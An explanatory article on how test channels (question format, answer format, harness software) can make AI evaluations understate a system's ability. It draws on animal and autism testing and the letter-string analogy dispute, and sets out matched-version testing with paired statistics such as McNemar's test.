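# Whether AI tests that use an unsuitable input or output channel understate what a system can do

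## What a test channel is and how it can hide an ability

Researchers, companies and governments judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely by giving them questions or tasks and counting the successes. The count depends on the form of the test as well as on the system. Test designers decide whether a question arrives as text or as a picture, whether the answer must be a single letter or a mouse click, and what notes or tools the system may use. When those decisions suit the system badly, it can fail at something it is able to do. Psychologists ran into this problem with animals and children long before anyone tested AI systems, and their cases show how it arises and how hard it is to prove.

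Elephants had done poorly on a puzzle that chimpanzees solve, in which the animal must use a nearby object, often a stick, to get food that is out of reach. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) first tried the usual version, placing fruit beyond the bars of an indoor enclosure at the National Zoo in Washington and giving three Asian elephants bamboo sticks. None of them reached for the fruit with a stick, although they used the sticks to scratch themselves and pry at the doors.

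The researchers then moved outdoors, where they hung fruit from a cable above trunk height and left out sticks. They also provided a plastic cube for Kandula, a seven-year-old male, to stand on, and an aluminium tub for the two adult females. Kandula did not use the cube to get food in the first six sessions. In the seventh, he rolled it under the branch, put his front feet on it and took the branch with his trunk. The next day he used the cube nine times to reach food and other things. Later he fetched it from a passageway where it was out of sight when he entered the yard. When the researchers took it away, he rolled a tractor tyre into place instead.

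Foerder and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to elephants having to hold the stick with their trunks. An elephant locates food by smell and touch at the trunk's tip, and gripping a stick curls that tip backwards and may close it. A chimpanzee loses nothing comparable by holding a stick in its hand. On this account, the stick puzzle deprived the elephant of its main food-finding organ while it reached for food.

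The experiment does not establish this account, though it is plausible. Indoors, the elephants had only sticks, but bars were also in the way. Outdoors, the sticks and the cube were both in the yard from the first session, so the experiment did not cleanly compare the two tools. Even with the cube available, Kandula needed seven sessions. The females never used the tub in 28 sessions. One of them, Kandula's mother, had moved objects and stood on them to reach things several times as an adolescent, so her failure is weak evidence about what she could do, even though the tub left her trunk free.

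The effect is better measured in humans. The Wechsler scales, the most common intelligence tests, consist of ten or more subtests, each with its own spoken instructions, and several require the test-taker to understand and produce speech. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a single test of 60 geometric patterns, each with a missing piece that the test-taker picks from a set of options. It needs little instruction and no speech. *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence* (Dawson, Soulières and colleagues, 2007) compared the results of 38 autistic children on the two tests. The children scored on average 30 percentile points higher on Raven's than on the Wechsler scales, and some scored more than 70 points higher. Typically developing children showed no such difference.

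Later studies had mixed results. In *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence II*, Soulières, Dawson and colleagues (2011) studied people with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis for people on the autistic spectrum without early speech delay. The 25 Asperger children averaged the 59th percentile on Raven's and the 52nd on the Wechsler scales, and this gap did not differ significantly from the control children's (72nd and 69th). The 32 Asperger adults did show a significantly larger gap than their controls. Soulières and colleagues also report that Bölte, Dziobek and Poustka (2009) found a relative advantage on Raven's only in autistic people with a Wechsler IQ under 85, while Charman and colleagues (2011) found higher Raven's scores across a large population-based sample of schoolchildren on the spectrum. The effect seems real, but its size varies, so one cannot simply add 30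 points to any autistic child's Wechsler result.

Spoken instructions can't explain the whole gap either. Asperger adults show it too, even though they tend to do best on the Wechsler's verbal subtests. The two tests also differ in content, since the Wechsler scales include vocabulary and general knowledge. And autistic children scored as well on Block Design, a Wechsler subtest in which the child copies patterns with blocks, as they did on Raven's, which suggests that a particular strength with visual patterns accounts for some of the difference. Soulières and colleagues reply that Raven's probably measures the same thing in autistic children as in other children, because the same items were hard for both groups (a correlation of 0.96).

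The obstacle is easier to identify in children with impaired hearing. *Autism-Specific Covariation in Perceptual Performances* (Meilleur, Berthiaume and colleagues, 2014) cites a finding that these children score in the average range on Raven's but in the range of intellectual disability on the Wechsler verbal scale. Anyone who took the verbal score as a measure of their general intelligence would badly underestimate it.

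### Channel, ability and score

A test's *channel* is how the question reaches the system, what form the answer must take, and what the system may keep or use in between. The system's *ability* is what it can do under suitable conditions, and its *score* is how well it did on a particular test.

Psychologists and linguists make the same distinction between competence (ability) and performance (score), which goes back to Noam Chomsky's work on grammar in the 1960s. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of native English speakers who blurt out "I swimmed yesterday" even though they know how to conjugate the verb. Saying that a machine "knows" something can be criticised as treating it as a person, so Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define both terms without that word. Performance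 is how closely a system's behaviour fits some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. Fair conditions also exclude success by luck, such as on a test whose right answers happen to be very common words.

A test score can overstate or understate ability. A student who cheats may score well without knowing the subject, while one who knows it may panic and do badly. An unsuitable channel hides ability in the way panic does. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study AI guard only against overstating ability, since they hesitate to infer ability from a good score yet infer a lack of ability from a bad one. They grant that some caution about good scores is reasonable, because people have a habit of crediting machines with human qualities on thin evidence.

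The obvious way to find out which kind of student one is dealing with is to change the channel, though this does not always favour the test-taker. Firestone compares two cases. Babies drop their toys without seeming to consider where they will go, so a casual observer might conclude that they do not expect unsupported things to fall. But babies also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists instead showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the babies looked longer at the floating ones, which showed that they did expect unsupported things to fall and that judging them by their hand movements had hidden this.

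The other case is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might only be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. So researchers raised Nim in a human household and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some vocabulary and short phrases but never the rules for building sentences. Testing him through a more suitable channel strengthened the conclusion that chimpanzees do not learn human language, though the evidence comes from only one animal.

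Specialists in educational testing use the term *construct-irrelevant variance* for differences between scores that come from something other than the ability being tested. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) divides it into irrelevant difficulty, such as dense prose in a test of subject knowledge, and irrelevant easiness, such as clues in the format that give answers away.

### Language models and the software around them

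Several AI researchers have urged their field to borrow from animal psychology. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites such proposals from Rane and colleagues and from Voudouris and colleagues, who stress careful test design without human-centred assumptions.

Much current AI testing concerns *language models*. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that takes a stretch of text and calculates what is likely to come next. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how it learns. Its predictions start out no better than chance. After each prediction, the training procedure compares it with the word that actually followed and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. This is repeated across a vast amount of text. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and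 work through problems. To produce an answer, a program runs the model repeatedly, and each run adds one more piece of text.

Those pieces are *tokens*. A token may be a whole word or a fragment of one, and the breaks need not fall where a linguist would put them. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, split "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". This affects the test channel because a language model asked about the letters in a word receives a row of tokens, in which the letters do not appear as separate items as they do for a person reading the question on a page.

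A *multimodal model* handles more than text, for instance images or sound. A tester can present the same question as typed words, a screenshot or a recording, and a system may do well with one and badly with another. A person and a computer-vision system can also receive different input from the same photograph. Firestone points out that human vision is sharp and coloured at the centre and blurry and almost colour-blind towards the edges, while a computer-vision system may receive an image of uniform sharpness. A person can also usually name the object in their own words, while an image classifier often has to choose from a fixed list of labels.

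A *harness* is the software around a model during a test. It passes observations to the model, stores the history, offers tools and carries out the model's actions. The harness matters most for agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes them as calling tools, changing the state of their environment and adapting to intermediate results. In a test that involves booking a train ticket on a website, the harness takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, the model says where to click, and the harness performs the click and takes another screenshot. If the harness discards the earlier screenshots, and the price of the cheapest train appeared only on the first, the model has no way to look it up again, so the score depends on the harness as well as the model.

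### A simple model of the loss

A little arithmetic shows how much a channel can take away. Divide a test item into three steps, and let each chance be the chance that a step succeeds given that the step before it did:

chance of success = chance of taking the question in × chance of solving it × chance of expressing the answer

A test might give a multimodal model 100 word problems as photographs and require each answer in a strict format. Suppose the model reads 90 of the problems correctly, solves 80% of those, which makes 72, and puts 70% of its solutions into the required format. It then scores about 50%, even though it solves 80% of the problems it reads correctly.

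The tester can't see this from the final score, because a system with a perfect channel and an ability of about 50% would get the same result. To work out the model's ability, the tester needs separate estimates for the input and output steps, and can then divide them out: 0.504 / (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.8. A model that solved every problem it took in would still score only 63%, and further improvement in its reasoning could not raise that score.

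A test channel can also cause systems to be ranked in the wrong order. A rival system might solve only 60% of the problems but take in 95% of the questions and format 95% of its solutions properly. It would score 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.95, or about 54%, and rank above the better problem-solver.

The last of the three steps is especially suspect. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reports that 21.1% of benchmarks (standard test sets) for language models require a specific output format that can itself be hard for models. This figure doesn't measure how many points models lose because of the requirement.

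The formula leaves out a good deal, including interactions between the steps. Suppose the model would solve 80 of the 100 problems if it read them all correctly, but it misreads 10. If those 10 all come from the 20 it could not have solved anyway, it still has 80 solutions to express, and it scores 56. If they all come from the 80 it could have solved, it has 70 solutions and scores 49. The model's ability and its rates of misreading and bad formatting are the same in both cases. The effort of meeting a format may also disturb the reasoning itself, in which case solving and expressing are no longer separate stages.

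The formula also leaves out guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a system that guessed blindly whenever any step failed would get a quarter of its 49.6 failures right, raising its score from about 50% to about 63%. A system with no relevant ability would get 25%. The formula also assumes that the channel can only lower a score, because every factor in the product is at most one. Real channels can raise a score through Messick's irrelevant easiness. The formula is a way of thinking about lost points, and applying it to a real test and reporting the quotient as the system's ability would be a mistake without checking these assumptions.

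### Auxiliary oversight

Millière and Rathkopf call the neglect of such losses *auxiliary oversight*. An earlier version of their article (Millière and Rathkopf 2024) defined it as assuming that a language model's failures on a test always show that it lacks the ability. The 2026 version defines it more mildly, as overlooking the possibility that something else caused the failure. This definition is more useful because few evaluators would defend the "always", but it is easy to overlook other causes by not checking for them.

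They see two ways in which a test design can lead to it. Either the testers give the model less support than people get for the same task, or they include some component that is trivial for people and not for the model. The causes of failure that have nothing to do with the ability under test, which they call auxiliary factors, come in at least three kinds:

- An *auxiliary task demand* is a separate requirement that the test adds, as when a model must state which of two sentences is better English although the tester only wants to know whether it is sensitive to grammar, a case that Hu and Frank studied in 2024.
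- A *test-time computational bottleneck* is a limit on how much processing the model can do on the task itself, much as a student may fail at a sum in the head and manage it on paper.
- *Mechanistic interference* occurs when the model has learned a procedure that would solve the problem, but another process inside it gets in the way.

Millière and Rathkopf ran a small demonstration of the bottleneck, using an experimental model by Geiping and colleagues that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it answers, without writing out any working. One item was a sentence about putting glow sticks in mason jars, in which somebody needs larger jars because the (blank) were too big. After a few repetitions, the model rated "jars" the likelier word. After more repetitions, the same model, given the same sentence, correctly favoured "glow sticks". This is a single item,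 but Geiping and colleagues had found that extra repetitions also raised the model's results on reasoning benchmarks.

The evidence for interference comes from much simpler networks trained to do modular addition, where sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues (2022) found that such a network could already contain a general method for these sums and still do badly on new ones, because answers it had memorised during training competed with the method. Its results improved once further training had removed the memorised answers.

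Testers can address the other two kinds from outside the system, by dropping the extra demand or allowing more processing. Interference happens inside the system, so a new channel may not remove it. Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that a method which loses out to a rival process is only a fragile ability, and that the low score is therefore fair. They answer that the working method exists and that researchers can isolate it from whatever suppresses it. That is a good answer where researchers have isolated the method, as in the clock sums. Where they haven't, a model that still fails after a change of channel may lack the ability, or may have it and be unable to use it, and the score will be the same in both cases.

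## Deciding whether the channel is part of the ability

Whether a channel is suitable depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 algebra questions correctly when given them as screenshots, and 85 when given the same questions as typed text. The 40% is good evidence that the model cannot do this algebra reliably from screenshots, but a tester who saw only that score would be wrong to conclude that the model cannot do the algebra. The tester cannot work out from the score alone which claim to make, so the first step in designing a test is to write down the claim, including any channel that is part of it.

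### Three purposes of a score

Most such claims serve one of three purposes. One is to describe a general ability, such as doing algebra. Reading a screenshot isn't part of that ability, since people do algebra on paper, in their heads and, if they are blind, without pictures. The typed version is therefore the better test, though typed text is also a channel and may itself lower the model's score.

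A company may instead want to predict performance in a particular use. If pupils will photograph their homework with its app, the photograph is part of the task and the 40% is the relevant score. A test with typed questions would lead the company to expect more than twice the score its customers get. The test should also process each photograph as the app does, including any text recognition the app runs before passing the input to the model.

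The remaining purpose is to establish an upper bound on the harm a system could do. If a question fails as a screenshot, a person who wants help with something dangerous can retype it as text, add tools, and try again as often as they like. A tester who wants to rule out such help therefore has to look for the best result a determined user could get. Evaluators call this *elicitation*, a deliberate effort to get a system to show the most it can do through prompting, tools or further training. A low score from one awkward channel doesn't establish an upper bound, and even the 85% shows only that the model can do at least that well. Using an unsuitable channel is most serious for this purpose because decisions about releasing a model may depend on that bound.

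### When a demand is auxiliary

Once the claim is written down, the tester can go through everything the test requires and ask which requirements fall outside the claim. Millière and Rathkopf call a requirement an *auxiliary demand* when it both lowers the score and is conceptually independent of the ability under test.

In their grammar study, Hu and Frank ask models which of two sentences is better English. This question meets both conditions. It lowers scores, because models often do better when the tester instead compares the probabilities they give to the two sentences. Judging grammar when asked is also different from being sensitive to it, since many fluent speakers cannot explain any of their language's rules.

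The two conditions need different kinds of support. An experiment can show that a requirement lowers the score, as the typed questions do in the algebra example, but it can't show that reading a picture is independent of algebra, because that depends on what one means by "algebra". It helps to start by asking whether someone could have the ability without the extra skill. A blind mathematician can do algebra without being able to see a picture. If the claim were about reading charts, the answer would be no, and the picture would have to stay in the test.

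A channel makes a test understate an ability only if using the channel is separate from that ability and also causes mistakes. Reading screenshots is a separate skill from algebra, but if a model reads every screenshot perfectly, reading can't explain its mistakes. Schoolchildren lose many points in long addition by carrying digits incorrectly, but carrying is part of long addition.

All this assumes that we know what it is for a model to have an ability, and what would be evidence of one. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that model evaluation has become a field of its own, with government grants and the attention of regulators, without anyone having examined the notion of a model's ability. On a traditional account of human ability, you can swim if, in suitable circumstances, you would succeed when you tried. That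 is sensible, but we still have to decide which circumstances are suitable, including which channel.

More technical definitions also don't settle whether the channel is part of the ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability if the model's chance of solving it within a computation limit is above some threshold. This excludes lucky guesses, but it also means that a model can gain a capability when the tester raises the limit, even if the model hasn't changed. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, because a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or from software that misreads the answer. That is a good reason not to rely on single items, but a model that fails on every screenshot also shows a stable pattern,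 so we can't use stability to decide whether the screenshot belongs in the test.

### The letter-string dispute

A long argument about letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to apply the condition of independence. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed such puzzles as a small-scale way to study analogy, the ability to apply a relation from one case to another.

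In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave a set of letter-string analogy problems to GPT-3 and 57 students. The problems used six kinds of change: extending a sequence, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, replacing the first letter with the previous one, deleting a repeated letter, correcting a wrong letter in a sequence, and sorting. Harder versions added complications such as doubled letters or reversed order. GPT-3 scored higher than the students on average, and its lead came mainly from the simplest problems. Webb and colleagues concluded that large language models had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without training on the task.

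The scoring involves a judgement. Someone who answers *i j k e* has also followed a rule, "replace the last letter with *e*", but Webb and colleagues marked the answer that seemed more abstract to them as correct. Their critics scored the answers the same way.

The critics worried that GPT-3's training text might have contained many similar puzzles. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, printed a shuffled alphabet in each question, beginning *x y l k w b*, and widened the step from one letter to two. GPT-3 then got less than 10% right on four of the six kinds of problem, while 121 students still did well. GPT-3's accuracy held up on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting, where the question already contains every letter of the answer.

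Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, ran a more systematic version. They followed a design from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which changes the usual conditions of a task, for instance by asking for arithmetic in base 9. A model with a general procedure should do about as well under the new conditions, but one that relies on familiar material should do worse. Lewis and Mitchell reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and recruited 136 people for comparison. Across all the alphabets, including the normal one, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well whatever the alphabet, but the models did worse as it became less familiar.

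They had also checked that the models could follow a strange alphabet. When given one, GPT-4 correctly named the letter after a certain letter at least 99% of the time and the letter before it at least 93% of the time.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet had added an auxiliary demand. They argued that solving the puzzle requires working out the positions of letters in an unfamiliar list, which involves counting, and that language models count badly. They therefore let GPT-4 write and run code, without telling it to do so or what to use the code for. It typically wrote a short program to look up the position of each letter.

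GPT-4 did about as well as people on Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet when it could run code. In the journal version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) reported 21.7% accuracy without code. The code-equipped model scored 22.5% when they told it not to run any, so the gain came from running code rather than from another difference in the set-up. Letting GPT-4 reason in writing helped, but less than code did. When they asked it how far apart two letters were in that alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

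The recovery was uneven, though. The 2024 version lists 50 errors in 120 problems with code, so GPT-4 got 58% right. It solved all 20 problems that involved extending a sequence or moving the last letter forward by one place. It failed all 20 repair problems and 14 of the 20 sorting problems, although in 16 of the repair failures it had followed another valid rule. One cluster of errors supports the counting explanation. In the ten problems that involved extending a sequence by a two-place step, GPT-4 used code to measure the step only once. It solved that problem and failed the other nine, in which it had assumed a step of one place.

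Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the reply. They argued that solving the puzzles requires knowing only which letter follows which, not that *b* is the sixth letter, and GPT-4 had passed a check of that knowledge almost perfectly. Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed the puzzles to avoid arithmetic, so solving them by numbering the letters defeats their purpose.

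The two sets of checks do not conflict, because Lewis and Mitchell asked for the neighbour of a given letter, while Webb and colleagues showed two letters and asked for the distance between them. A solver needs something like both skills, first to notice in the example that the letter has moved by one place, and then to make the same move elsewhere. GPT-4 could apparently make the move but often failed to notice it. Noticing it could be a matter of counting, and so an auxiliary demand, or a matter of spotting a relation between two things, which is close to what "analogy" means.

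*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, leans towards the latter. It attributes the models' trouble partly to *re-representation*, or recasting a problem to make the similarity easier to see, which psychologists usually treat as part of analogical reasoning. Webb and colleagues accept that the code did some of this recasting by turning strange letters into familiar number sequences, but they reply that people recast problems too and that GPT-4 wrote the code unprompted. Their reply supports the claim that GPT-4 and its code tool together have the ability, which is separate from the claim that the model has it alone. People disagree over a similar point when they argue about what help to allow in ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of interactive puzzle games.

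Millière and Rathkopf cautiously favor the counting explanation. They say that people also have to count steps but can glance back at the printed alphabet, so counting may be easier for them. This is plausible, but neither side tested it in their experiments.

Counting can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. Webb and colleagues had also used three-by-three grids of digits in which the solver fills in a missing entry, always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap to other positions, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people scored 72% on the original grids and 77% on the altered ones. GPT-4 could locate the gap in a simple grid, whichever of the nine positions it was in. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's score, so unfamiliar material doesn't always lower it.

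Newer models showed a similar weakness on the letter puzzles. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models on the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of keyboard symbols. The children scored 62%, 66% and 67%. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 85% to 63% to 48%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 from 68% to 62% to 46%. The models had trouble finding the letter two places away, which may explain some of the errors. But Claude 3.5 found nearby letters similarly well in all three alphabets and its puzzle scores still fell, which counts against the view that missing knowledge of the alphabet explains everything. Stevenson and colleagues also capped each answer at ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning or code, so their results don't contradict the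 result with code.

Some researchers have looked for an answer inside the models. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes components that turn tokens into abstract variables and then continue a pattern over those variables. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) extends this analysis to letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. After two examples of moving the first letter back in the alphabet, Google's Gemma produced the new first letter correctly 24% of the time and the unchanged last letter every time. So working out the new letter can be the hard part even when the alphabet isn't shuffled. But this only weakly supports the counting explanation, because a model can copy an unchanged letter without understanding the rule.

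Both sides can accept that GPT-4 did badly on shuffled alphabets by itself and about as well as people when it could run code. They disagree about what ability this shows. Lewis and Mitchell narrowed their claim to one family of models in the published version of their longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025). The GPT and Claude models in these experiments came out between 2022 and 2024, so their scores can't be used to judge what the leading models of late 2026 can do. A company that only wants to predict performance can ignore the dispute, and should test with code if its product can run code.

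### Can the excuse be refuted?

Every test requires something besides the ability it is meant to measure, so a defender can always blame a failure on something else and maintain that the model "really" has the ability, however many tests it fails. For the grid result, a defender could say that a language model writes from left to right, so filling a gap in the middle of a grid makes a demand unrelated to reasoning. If that turned out to be false, the defender could think of another explanation. Defining competence as what a system can do under ideal conditions makes this problem worse, because one can always say that the conditions were not ideal.

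This is a serious objection to blaming auxiliary demands for a failure after the fact. Testers can meet it by stating in advance what the demand is, which change to the test will remove it, and which items should improve as a result. If the scores do not improve after they make the change, they accept the failure as real.

One excuse in the letter-string dispute failed in this way. Before Hodel and West had tested any people, the lead researcher of the original study objected that their altered problems would be much harder for humans too. Results from 121 students refuted this clear prediction. The counting explanation did better. Webb and colleagues proposed it only after seeing the critics' results, but an explanation can come after the failure it explains if it comes before the test of the remedy. They then tested their explanation in a new experiment that could have contradicted it.

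Someone who blames left-to-right writing for the grid result could do the same. They might predict that GPT-4's score will recover if it first copies out the grid with the rows and columns in reverse order, which moves a gap in the top left corner to the end. If the score on those grids returned to about 81%, that would support the explanation. If it stayed near 48%, they should give the explanation up.

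Before accepting a failure, the tester has to check that the change removed the demand. In the nine failed problems with a two-place step, GPT-4 could have used code to measure the step but did not. Anyone who looked only at those scores would have concluded that help with counting made no difference, even though the help had gone unused. Testers should also decide in advance how many changes they will try. Someone who tries thirty and reports only the one that worked is again explaining away the failures, since a score can rise by luck or because the new version gives away part of the answer.

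How much evidence a tester needs before accepting a failure depends on what the score is for. If it is meant to describe a general ability, one well-chosen change to the channel that doesn't raise the score is good evidence that the model lacks the ability, and later work can correct that conclusion if it is wrong. A tester who wants to estimate the most harm a model could do needs more evidence, because a user may find a change that the tester did not think of.

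## Building matched versions and measuring the gap

To check whether a channel lowers a system's score, a tester can give the system two *matched versions* of a test, which have the same content and differ only in channel, and keep everything else fixed. The *channel gap* is the difference between the two scores, in percentage points. *TokenSwap* (2026), a benchmark that replaces some of a question's words with pictures of the same things, subtracts the score on the version with pictures from the score on the plain text, so a positive gap means the model did better with text.

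This experiment is easier to run on a language model than on a person. People who have solved a problem as text remember it when they see the picture, so psychologists often give each version to a different group and accept the differences between the groups. A tester can give the same model both versions, starting a new session for each so that nothing carries over from one to the other.

### What to hold equal

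Matching the content is the hardest part. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses four subjects in which people already use both a written and a visual notation. A chess position can be a board diagram or a line of letters and digits (FEN notation), a molecule can be a drawing or a string of symbols, and a tune can be sheet music or typed letters. A network can be a drawing of dots and lines or a table of 0s and 1s that records which dots connect. Standard software produced each image from the text, and every question had to be solvable from either version alone. The benchmark has 3,200 four-option multiple-choice questions.

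Tang and colleagues avoided screenshots of text because a screenshot mainly tests whether a model can recognise letters. That choice suits their interest in reasoning, but it makes the gap harder to interpret because the two versions may call for different amounts of reasoning. For example, a bishop's diagonal is easy to see on a diagram but has to be worked out from FEN notation. A company with a homework app would learn more from testing with a plain photograph of the typed question.

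Even good conversion software leaves mismatches. FEN records whether each king may still castle, which depends on earlier moves, but a board diagram doesn't show this. Tang and colleagues say that such differences affect very few of their questions. A tester can look for mismatches by listing the facts needed to answer each item and asking someone to find each fact in both versions.

It also helps to change things that shouldn't matter. When Tang and colleagues lowered the images' resolution, removed their colour or turned them upside down, scores moved by at most 3.1%, so the gap did not depend much on how they had drawn the images.

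Giving the model both versions at once can expose a problem that neither version shows alone. On the network questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 79.1% from the table of 0s and 1s, 68.4% from the drawing and 99.9% with both. Two smaller GPT-5 models also scored 77% to 79% from the table and at least 99% with both, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 97.4% from the table alone. Three models of different sizes are unlikely to have almost the same limit on their ability. The network questions are divided equally among four tasks, so perhaps the GPT-5 models failed most of one task because they misunderstood a convention, such as whether the numbering of the dots starts at zero or one, and the drawing made it clear. This is a guess, but a tester who sees this pattern should read the failed items before treating 79.1% as a measure of GPT-5's reasoning about networks.

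The rest of the set-up needs the same care:

- **Instructions and examples.** The wording should be identical except where it has to name the input ("the picture below"). If one version comes with two solved examples, the other needs the same two, presented in its own channel.
- **Budget.** An equal limit can still favour one version. Suppose a model uses 800 tokens to solve a typed problem and 1,200 to solve the same problem from a picture, because it describes the picture first. A limit of 1,000 tokens cuts off only the picture answers. The tester should set the limit well above what either version needs and count how many answers run into it.
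- **Scoring rule.** The same grader should mark both versions. If the versions ask for answers in different forms, the tester should mark a sample by hand to check that the grader is equally strict with both.

The items also need to be moderately difficult. If a model gets nearly everything right, or does little better than guessing, there is no room for a gap to appear. Meta's Llama 3.2 11B scored 28.9% from text and 33.0% from images on SEAM, where guessing gives 25%, so its scores are weak evidence of which channel suits it.

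### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 500 items twice, once from text and once from images, with these results:

| | Right from the image | Wrong from the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Right from the text** | 300 | 60 |
| **Wrong from the text** | 20 | 120 |

It gets 360 items right from text (72%) and 320 from images (64%), so the channel gap is 8 points. To see how precise that is, give each item a difference of +1 if the model is right only from text, −1 if it is right only from the image, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is 40/500, or 0.08, and its standard error is

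√(60 + 20 − (60 − 20)²/500) / 500 = √76.8 / 500 ≈ 0.0175

or about 1.75 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, which runs from about 4.6 to 11.4 points. If the model kept disagreeing with itself at the same rate, narrowing this to 2 points either side would take about 1,500 items.

McNemar's test asks whether a gap like this could be luck. If the channel made no difference, an item that the model gets right in only one version would be equally likely to favour text or images. There are 80 such items, so we'd expect a split of about 40 to 40, as if we had tossed 80 coins. The actual split is 60 to 20, and the test statistic is

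(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

A statistic above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and a statistic of 20 or more would occur less than once in 10,000 times. The calculation leaves out the other 420 items because an item with the same result in both versions shows no difference between them.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this test to compare two ways of scoring the same model on the same pairs of sentences. It subtracts one from the difference before squaring, which makes the test slightly more cautious and would give 19.0 here. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which includes a benchmark for Yiddish, calculates the exact coin-toss probability, which is better for small tests. With 100 items in the same proportions, 12 would favour text and 4 would favour images. The simple statistic would be 4, just large enough to be significant at the 5%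 level, but the exact probability of a split at least that uneven is 7.7%.

Small tests also produce very wide intervals. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two models on the same questions, and one of its intervals extended 25 points either side of the estimate. A tester who finds no significant gap on a test like that has little evidence that the two versions are equivalent.

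### Why the items should stay paired

A tester who ignored the pairing and treated 72% and 64% as scores on two unrelated sets of 500 items would get an interval from 2.2 to 13.8 points. They would then need about 1,400 items in each version to match the precision of the paired analysis. Pairing helps because items that are hard as text tend to be hard as images too, and comparing each item with itself removes that shared difficulty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) describes this as a free gain in precision. Miller compares two models on the same questions, but the formula also works for one model and two channels.

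Even when versions are paired, questions about the same material aren't independent. If a test asks ten questions about each chart, one misread axis can make all ten answers wrong, so the tester has fewer independent observations than questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for this grouping.

Running many comparisons also risks false alarms. At the 5% threshold, 40 comparisons would produce about two even if no channel made any difference. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which gives models the same items under different prompts, handles this well. Its written plan specified 28 of the 40 comparisons before the main runs, and its analysis adjusts for the number of tests.

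### Why repeated runs matter

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this *prediction noise* and distinguishes it from *data noise*, which comes from using a limited sample of questions. Pairing can greatly reduce data noise, and averaging over repeated runs reduces prediction noise.

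A model's total score can stay stable while many of its individual verdicts change. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports a retest in which Anthropic's Opus 5 had to reject 18 flawed items. It rejected 9 on the first run and 8 on the second, but seven of its verdicts changed between the runs even though the test was the same.

In the worked example, suppose the model has an even chance of being right in each version on 80 of the 500 items. On average, it will get 20 of these right only from the image. Luck alone could therefore account for all 20 image-only items, and a tester would be wrong to cite them as problems the model solves better from pictures. The 8-point gap would remain, because this kind of luck is equally likely to help either version. Running the text version twice would show how often the model's answers change when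 the channel stays the same.

The number of runs needed depends on how much of the noise comes from the model. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce the variance of the score by a third, and four reduce it by half. More runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

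Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from one third to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions, it scores 67% on average. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets every question right on which its chance was above half, and its score rises to 75%. Such a change could affect one version more than the other and so create or hide a gap.

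### What each outcome supports

| Outcome | What it supports | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in one channel, succeeds in the other | The model has the ability, and the channel in which it fails hides it | Whether the easier version gives away answers |
| Fails in both | The model lacks the ability, provided that both channels suit it | Whether it can handle very easy items through each channel |
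| Succeeds in both | The model has the ability, and neither channel hides much of it | Whether it could have guessed or memorised the answers |
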